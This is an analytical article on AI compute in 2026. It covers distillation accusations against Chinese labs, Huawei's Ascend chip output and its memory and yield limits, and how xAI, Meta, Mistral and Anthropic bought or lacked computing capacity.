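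The Business Times reports that OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek much earlier, but Tom's Hardware noted in February that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not explained its evidence in detail.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July 2026 that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several other leading Chinese labs also deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Moonshot's denial came before Anthropic published its September count. It concerns the cause of K3's performance, so Moonshot could have collected millions of Claude's answers and still owe most of the improvement to a better design.

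It is even harder to establish how much distillation helped. Anthropic says its research found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can significantly improve a model, but it gives no figures. Measuring the effect on K3 would require retraining it without the disputed data, which only Moonshot could do.

The most useful evidence comes from a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's development, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get. A company that didn't benefit from distillation would have no reason to look for other models to distill. But this is the account of one anonymous source, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

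### Z.ai's late model and its new design

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, seems to have had the same problem. According to two people familiar with the matter, it had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. One of them told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, this person said, but the new US rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, stresses that all these details come from insiders.

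The US rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of the failure to release the model that month. The model may also be late for ordinary reasons, since it is four times the size of GLM-5, Z.ai's earlier flagship. If Z.ai used the same amount of text and the same share of the weights for each token, pre-training would take about four times the compute, and training on a competitor's answers would do little to reduce that. But if the source is right about the safeguards, Z.ai was counting on another company's model when it set its schedule.

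An earlier release also fits the accusations, though loosely. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the August model used the same base as its predecessor and that Z.ai credited the improvement to post-training. Z.ai also claimed that the model was better at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later said that Z.ai had tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of American models before this release, and that it gave up on Fable because safeguards spoiled the results. The gains are consistent with distillation, which would have helped in post-training and in fields such as cybersecurity. But Z.ai could have achieved them with reinforcement learning, and it had already advertised them when Anthropic made the accusation.

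On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, normally once. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice, and the second pass refines the results of the first. This adds calculation for each token but no extra weights, so the weights take up no more memory.

The idea goes back to a 2018 design, according to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Z.ai says that models trained this way from the start did worse than conventional ones for the same compute. Its engineers therefore adapted the finished GLM-5. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, they found a noticeable improvement for about 10 per cent more training compute.

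If the claim about GLM-5.4 is right, better design has given Z.ai the performance of a model about three or four times as large. But the company published no full benchmark results with the release, and nobody had independently confirmed the comparison. Z.ai admits that the model tends to reason for too long. In one early test described in Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens.

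The new design therefore seems to use less compute for training but more for inference. That trade-off could suit a Chinese developer, since inference chips are easier to get than large training clusters. Z.ai gave some subscribers 50 per cent more use of GLM-5.4 than of GLM-5.3, which suggests that it was not severely short of inference capacity.

### Dependence on the leader's compute

Part of the capability that a follower gains through distillation comes from the leader's chips. The gain looks like an improvement in algorithmic efficiency because the follower gets more capability from the same number of its own chips. A good model from a lab with few chips therefore does not prove that those chips would have been enough if nobody else had trained a better one. The advantage also lasts only as long as the follower can get the leader's answers. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports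 that DeepSeek is also struggling with the new safeguards.

One reply is that American labs also learn from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their methods, which took compute to develop. A lab that reads about a successful design can skip many of the failed trials behind it. It is hard to tell how much American labs benefit, because they disclose little about how they train their best models. Some published research does draw on Chinese work. Busbridge and colleagues cite a DeepSeek paper on scaling, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* relies on the Qwen experiment to argue for distillation.

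So the leading labs also depend on other developers, but less than those developers depend on them. A lab still needs its own chips to apply a published method, and its competitors can apply the same one. Anthropic can also close accounts used for distillation, while DeepSeek cannot withdraw a method it has already published. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, American labs would have to find the next improvements themselves, and they have far more chips for the experiments.

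## Huawei and the attempt to build a domestic replacement

Distillation and better methods let a Chinese developer get more out of each chip, but it still needs chips. If it cannot buy or rent American ones, it has to turn to Chinese designers. The largest is Huawei, a phone and telecoms equipment maker in Shenzhen, which has put a lot of money into its Ascend accelerators. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that the company spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none.

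Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, with about one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Whether more money would raise Huawei's output depends on which part of production limits it.

### Designing and printing the processor

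Design is probably Huawei's strongest point. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire opposes selling advanced chips to China, yet he ranks Huawei's 910B and 910C among the most powerful chips ever made with their generation of manufacturing technology. The problem is that this technology is old. Nvidia last used it for its best accelerators with the A100 of 2020.

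Factories make chips by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more errors. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips.

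SMIC cannot currently buy the missing machines at any price, and Epoch AI expects Chinese equivalents only after 2030. In July 2026, Semafor mentioned reports that a state-backed company would mass-produce lithography machines. Shares in the Dutch supplier ASML fell sharply on the reports. But Chinese machines of the older kind would add capacity without printing finer patterns.

Money helps SMIC expand with the machines it can get. Patel and his colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei also used money to get around SMIC for a while. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), it used another company, Sophgo, to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in breach of US controls. The wafers contained 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon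 that do the calculations, at about $170 each. That was enough for 1.05 million 910Cs, which need two dies each, and 800,000 of the older 910B.

### Paying for dies that fail

Some dies on every wafer have a defect that makes them useless. The share that work, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the die)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip. If 70 per cent of these chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate.

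This probably explains why Huawei made its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, slower at arithmetic than the 910C of 2025. Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce more than three times as many good ones.

A rich company can make up for a poor yield by paying for extra wafers, as long as the factory has them to spare. Yields also tend to improve with practice, so spending on production now should make later chips cheaper.

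Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Caixin Global's *Huawei Targets 1.4 Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026) reports that SMIC's shares rose by nearly 19 per cent after Huawei announced the plan. Money helps because China can still import most of the bonding machines needed for stacking. But a stack works only if both dies do, and in Epoch AI's example, only about 1 per cent of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would have two working dies. Huawei is therefore starting with small phone chips and will not use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies two years earlier.

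### High-bandwidth memory

In 2025 Huawei had more processor dies than it could use. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would produce enough that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, on top of those from TSMC, but that Huawei would ship only 805,000 accelerators because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, and more than 5 million if memory were not a limit. Memory was therefore the binding constraint. Consistent with this, China asked the United States in trade talks in 2025 to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask it to relax those on lithography machines.

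Huawei had been relying on a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Before the deadline, the South Korean company Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, more than half of the 13 million that Chinese companies accumulated. Money was enough to secure a large supply, but only until the controls took full effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

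Huawei can now buy foreign memory only by smuggling it. Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, which it calls very conservative. At that price, the 96 gigabytes in an Ascend 950DT would cost $1,440, or 7 per cent of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. Huawei could pay several times as much and still have good reason to buy, so a shortage of sellers must limit it more than a shortage of money. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

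The lasting solution is to make HBM in China, but money helps with that only after a delay. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, to expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei will have to share this supply with other Chinese chip designers. If it outbids one of them, that company goes without until CXMT has built more capacity.

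### Output in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei got round the shortage. The last column converts each type of chip separately:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
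| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's is less than 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent at the high end of Epoch AI's range. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

SemiAnalysis was too pessimistic. It was about right on Chinese HBM, but it expected the foreign stockpile to be gone by the end of 2025, and it dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei built a chip, the 950PR, that uses slower memory for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 are of this type.

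McGuire's assumptions, converted in the same way, give a wider range and a figure for 2027:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 200,000–240,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 650,000 | 1.0 million |
| McGuire, high case | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 880,000 | – |

McGuire projects Huawei's computing power in 2027 at 1 per cent of Nvidia's in his median case and 2 per cent in his high case. He meant the high case to be implausibly generous, but its 2025 figure almost exactly matches Epoch AI's current estimate of 800,000 chips. His 2027 figures look harder to reach. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. To make that many a year earlier, it would need much more smuggled memory or many more chips that use slower memory.

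Better chips will not necessarily solve this. Huawei has brought forward its next model, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The 960DT does twice as much arithmetic as the 950DT but has three times as much memory, with 288 gigabytes compared with 96 in the smaller-memory version of the older chip. If memory is the limit, Huawei would therefore get a third less computing power from each gigabyte it puts into a 960DT than from each gigabyte in that version of the 950DT.

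### CloudMatrix 384: more chips and more electricity

Huawei's answer to weaker chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work almost like one machine. Nvidia's comparable system of 2025, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie compare the two, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives their total speeds. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second:

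| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power (Nvidia = 1) | 4.1 | 1 | 4.1 |

Each Ascend is less than a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but there are more than five times as many of them:

5.3 × 0.31 ≈ 1.7

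To match the speed of one Nvidia system, Huawei would need about 230 chips and two and a half times as much electricity. The extra electricity is a modest problem in China, which has added generating capacity equal to the entire US grid's since 2011. The connections are expensive too. Nvidia uses copper cables inside a single rack, while Huawei's system fills 16 racks and needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar design with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because it cost too much, used too much power and was unreliable.

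So a buyer with money and electricity can get a machine faster than Nvidia's. But Huawei's approach takes 3.2 times as many accelerators for the same speed, and China is short of accelerators. Both companies put eight stacks of HBM next to each chip, so Huawei also needs 3.2 times as many stacks, though older and smaller ones. One laboratory can make up for weak chips this way, but connecting the chips China already has doesn't increase the country's total computing power. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei would build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of their larger successors by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable racks.

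The successor due in late 2026 connects 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so data between distant chips has to pass through shared links. How well this works will depend on the software, and Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge it.

### Running models on Ascend

The evidence for Ascend is strongest in inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025) reports tests of DeepSeek's R1 on the system. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which suits the system because the engineers could put each expert on its own die and use the fast network to move tokens between them. Throughput per accelerator was 6,688 tokens per second for input and 1,943 for output. Relative to each chip's theoretical speed, both results were better than published figures for the H100 and H800.

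Most of the researchers work for Huawei, and they compared their system with other people's results instead of running the Nvidia chips themselves. Dividing by theoretical speed also makes a slower chip look more efficient when memory bandwidth is the limit, as it often is when a model writes its answer. But the results show that good engineers can get strong performance from an Ascend on a model they know well. Faster responses reduced output, which fell to 538 tokens per second when Zuo and his colleagues cut the time allowed for each token from 50 to 15 milliseconds.

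Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia but the same memory bandwidth from either company. Money therefore substitutes for access to Nvidia chips fairly well in inference but much less well in training, even before accounting for Huawei's weaker software.

DeepSeek has moved its inference to Huawei. It optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips and for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek let Huawei's engineers, but not Nvidia's or AMD's, work with the model before the launch. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. At $20,000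 each, they would cost $3.2 billion, close to the 20 billion yuan that Liang reportedly hoped to spend on chips that year.

Domestic chips may also explain why the shortage has changed. In mid-2025, Mint wrote that China's best-funded labs could still start training runs of a similar scale to Western ones but lacked the chips to serve their users. By November 2026, Tencent was confident about its chip supply for inference but worried about its supply for training.

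### Training on Ascend

Training depends more on reliable software than inference does, because one fault can stop the whole run. In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Even with help from engineers Huawei sent, it could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia. Money was hardly the obstacle, since DeepSeek had both the chips and the supplier's help. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

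Extra engineers can fix bugs, but finding the bugs takes demanding users. CUDA improved through years of work with leading AI labs. Chinese developers could do the same for CANN now that they have fewer alternatives, and Huawei has published much of CANN's code so that they can change it. Huawei has also added hardware to the 950 that makes it easier to program the way Nvidia's customers are used to. Money speeds up this work, but Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA.

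There is little public evidence of a frontier-scale model trained wholly on Chinese chips. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, which it presumably trained on its own hardware, has 718 billion weights and uses 39 billion for each token. It is about the size of DeepSeek's V3 from 2024 and much smaller than the largest models of 2026. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported that labs such as DeepSeek still relied largely on Nvidia for training.

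Two months later The Straits Times carried an AFP report that DeepSeek was training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. If these models turn out to be close to the frontier, they will be the best evidence so far that Chinese hardware can replace Nvidia's for training. For now, the DeepSeek report is unconfirmed, and Alibaba has an interest in promoting its chips because it plans to list its chip division. The evidence would also be weaker if the developers used Chinese chips only for post-training, which needs less compute, rather than for the whole process.

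### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that export controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that he put Nvidia's share of the Chinese accelerator market at zero. That figure proved too low for the rest of the year because Nvidia later sold Hopper chips there, but American companies had clearly lost most of the market. When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales in 2025, it similarly argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than to develop its own.

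Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Semafor reported that Chinese chipmakers' first-half profits rose by 2,850 per cent. The Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen told AFP that the November 2026 rule on rented chips had made everyone "more determined to switch to domestic replacement".

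Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese output is too small for this to matter for years. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. SemiAnalysis adds that Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls existed, so sales of American chips would only tide Chinese developers over while domestic production grew. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not even satisfy demand in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* in Tom's Hardware.

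The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, while the bans on lithography machines and HBM limit how many Huawei can make. As long as those limits hold, extra demand cannot raise output much, so the defenders are right about the next year or two. But the extra demand does raise profits, which pay for factories and give Chinese memory makers a reason to expand. Huang's argument is therefore more plausible for the 2030s, when Huawei might be making millions of chips with Chinese memory. Even then, Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 puts output at only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

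Both critics and supporters of the export controls can cite the budget changes of December 2026. According to AsiaOne, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and related hardware in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of it to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba planned to spend more on its own T-Head chips. ByteDance planned to spend more on its own chips and to keep buying from Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon. Critics see this as Washington shifting billions of dollars from Nvidia to its competitors.

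Half of Tencent's Nvidia budget, about $2.2 billion, would buy some 110,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at the price Epoch AI assumes. That is a third of Huawei's estimated production of the chip in 2026, and DeepSeek wants half of that production. The same US rules also led TSMC to suspend some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers and steer those designers towards manufacturing processes several generations older.

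The companies had not decided how much to move, because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. If they all try to buy at once, much of their money could go to higher prices before production increases. The price of the 950PR had already risen about 20 per cent by May, when its buyers could still rent Nvidia chips abroad.

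## xAI, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic: what money buys when chips may be sold

Tencent and Alibaba are moving money to Chinese chips because US rules limit what they can get from Nvidia. American and French developers face no such limit, but money alone can't always buy them computing power quickly. In 2026 Anthropic had more than $100 billion in hand and still rationed its customers' usage.

### xAI and the two Colossus data centres

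Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. Between the two rounds, it turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus, which opened with 100,000 H100s. xAI got Colossus fully running in 122 days, according to DonanımHaber's *xAI, gigavat ölçekli Colossus 2 süper bilgisayarını hizmete aldı*. The site later grew to about 230,000 chips of several generations.

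In January 2026 xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, $5 billion more than it had planned. That month, Musk announced that a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, was running at 1 gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large power station. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* puts this stage at about 550,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. Musk expected the site to reach 1.5 GW by April.

That expansion seems to have taken longer. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the whole Memphis campus had 1.29 GW of power and 670,000 accelerators in September. If this includes the first Colossus, which uses about 300 megawatts (MW), Colossus 2 was still at about 1 GW eight months after Musk's announcement. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI counts only the power drawn by computing equipment and Musk may have included cooling. Epoch AI estimates the campus's capital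 cost at $48.7 billion, or about $73,000 per accelerator.

Electricity was the main obstacle, and money let xAI get it sooner than any developer could have by waiting for a grid connection. The Memphis grid could not supply enough, so xAI bought a mothballed power station in neighbouring Mississippi and ordered another from abroad because American suppliers had too few, as 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений* reports. Seven gas turbines of 35 MW each supported the site, and Tesla batteries smoothed the peaks. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was building a 1.2 GW power plant and planned to add 660,000 chips before the end of the year, for a total of 1.44 million.

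Money also bought xAI a place at the frontier. Its Grok 4 model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of standard tests when it came out in July 2025, two years after the company's launch, though OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it within weeks. A newcomer with enough capital and good researchers could therefore catch up quickly, but staying ahead and finding customers were harder.

In January 2026 xAI said that its two sites together had more than a million H100-equivalents. If that figure is right, xAI had a similar amount of compute to Anthropic, which was using about 1.2 million at the end of 2025. Four months later xAI, by then part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports Musk's explanation that his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. But he would have had good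 reason to keep the older chips for inference if Grok's users had needed them.

### Meta: chips, money and expensive researchers

Meta, which had been doing AI research for a decade when xAI started, invested about $72 billion in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s at about the same time.

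Llama 4 disappointed many developers when Meta released it in April 2025. Meta had advertised a high rank on LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, but had earned it with an experimental version that differed from the released model. Meta also postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family. A shortage of chips or money can hardly explain these problems.

Meta then spent heavily on people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that offers that large went only to a few senior people.

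Meta's purchases in 2026 are better evidence of where it stood than either man's remarks. Meta had chips that Anthropic wanted, yet it was paying Anthropic for a better product. It became one of Anthropic's largest customers while Anthropic's Claude Code led the market for automated programming, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Earlier that year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had phoned Wang to ask whether Meta could spare computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report, says Meta debated the request and decided against it for the time being.

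Meta has since replaced Llama with a new family of models called Muse, and it has been pushing its staff to use tools developed in-house. This may mean its own models are now good enough for the work, but Meta could also be accepting slightly worse models because they save it a lot of money.

High pay is also less effective at keeping researchers who cannot get chips. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the best-known AI researchers. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. Google's parent expected to invest up to $200 billion that year, but people familiar with the matter told the Journal that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

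### Mistral and other developers with less capital

Mistral has had legal access to Nvidia's best chips since former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in 2023. Its largest funding round by the end of 2025 raised €1.7 billion, or about $2 billion. At the cost per accelerator in Epoch AI's model of xAI's Memphis campus, that would pay for about 27,000 chips if Mistral spent it on nothing else. That is 4 per cent of the number xAI has there.

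Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion for each token, which makes it almost exactly the same size as DeepSeek's V3. Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200s, which have more memory than DeepSeek's H800s but calculate at about the same speed. As a French company, Mistral could legally have ordered 100,000 H200s, but it used only one and a half times as many chips as DeepSeek had used a year earlier under export restrictions. Mistral could not have paid for a cluster like Meta's, and it may not have wanted to compete with the largest American models, since it sells mainly to businesses and governments that want a European supplier.

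Small developers also get worse terms than they used to. A start-up could once rent a cluster from a large cloud provider without a long commitment. Providers now require contracts of several years, often with as much as 30 per cent paid in advance, and sometimes a guarantor. Tencent's advance payment to Oracle was also about 30 per cent, so it looks like an ordinary condition in a tight market rather than a penalty for being Chinese.

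A company with a signed contract may still not get chips. Arcee, an American start-up that develops open models, had secured capital and computing capacity from one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre ran late. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that far less capacity is available than companies have announced. Noah Shinn, whose AI assistant company Instinct had just raised $1 billion, has wondered whether to order capacity for 100 million users he does not yet have. The leases could ruin the company if those users never come.

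### How Anthropic ran short

Amodei described the same dilemma in February 2026, on a much larger scale. Anthropic's annual revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was at about $10 billion. Two more years at that rate would take it to $1 trillion, and a company has to reserve data-centre capacity one to two years in advance. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that if he ordered enough capacity for $1 trillion in revenue and revenue came to $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He therefore ordered less than the trend implied.

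Demand then grew even faster than the trend. In May, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reports his remarks correctly, but the headline is misleading. An annualised rate is what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year, so the growth within the quarter is its fourth root:

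planned: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8

actual: 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0

Demand for Anthropic's services tripled in the three months to the end of March, while the company had expected a rise of 80 per cent. Demand was therefore about 1.7 times what it had prepared for. The growth in annualised revenue, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, is consistent with this.

Users noticed the shortage. Anthropic's programming interface, through which other companies' software uses Claude, was available 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. That means almost 23 hours of outages, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99 per cent that established cloud providers usually achieve. The founder of the software company Retool said he preferred Claude but had switched to OpenAI because of the outages. Anthropic also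 tightened its usage limits at busy times and offered extra use at quiet ones.

Some of the complaints had nothing to do with chips. Anthropic admitted in April that three software bugs had made Claude Code worse for several weeks. Customers have also sued over the usage limits of Claude Max, a subscription that Anthropic advertised as giving "5x or 20x more usage". In November a US judge dismissed some of their claims but let key ones proceed, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026).

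### How long new capacity took

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, who is in charge of its compute, visited Musk's offices in late March 2026 to negotiate. On 6 May the companies announced that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists this agreement with two others from the same spring:

| Supplier | Capacity | Arrival |
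|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | More than 300 MW, over 220,000 Nvidia chips | Within a month |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | From 2027 |

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limit for paying Claude Code users and stopped lowering the limit for individual subscribers at busy times. Customers on the lowest API tier could now get 80,000 tokens a minute from its Opus models, up from 8,000, according to Shrivastava in *Anthropic hikes Claude usage limits for paid users post SpaceX compute deal*.

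Anthropic got chips from SpaceX about two months after Brown's visit because the data centre already existed and its owner was willing to give it up. The much larger agreements depend on hardware that suppliers still have to make and install.

The companies that own existing capacity often compete with the companies that want to buy it. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor, and that Anthropic has had trouble getting enough capacity from them. They also have reason to supply it, since sales through their cloud businesses produced almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

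### What the shortage cost Anthropic

An analyst told Fortune in May that the Colossus 1 deal might earn SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Anthropic has since agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, under two agreements that run into 2029. Either side can end each agreement with 90 days' notice after its first few months.

The accounts that Anthropic published before its stock-market listing show the effect. The figures for the third quarter come from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter that analyses the filing:

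| 2026 | Revenue | Spending on compute | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |

About half of the third-quarter spending, $5.0 billion, went on short-term compute, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it orders for several years. It does not say how much more, but the table allows a rough estimate. At the previous quarter's 48 cents, Anthropic would have spent about $8.2 billion, or $1.7 billion less. If higher prices explain the whole difference, it paid $5.0 billion for compute that would normally have cost $3.3 billion, a premium of about 50 per cent. The true premium could be higher, because Anthropic's methods became more efficient over the same period, which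 reduced spending and offset part of the premium. It could be lower if much of the new capacity went to research, which brings in no immediate revenue.

Moonshot's August contracts were far more expensive, at 350 per cent above the American rate. Both companies were buying in a hurry that summer, during the same global shortage, so Moonshot's legal position probably explains part of the difference. However, its contracts may also have covered other services, and it is a riskier customer.

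### Short of compute with $131 billion in hand

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still had $131 billion of it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that, among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June. Anthropic's offering in November raised about $81 billion more at $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

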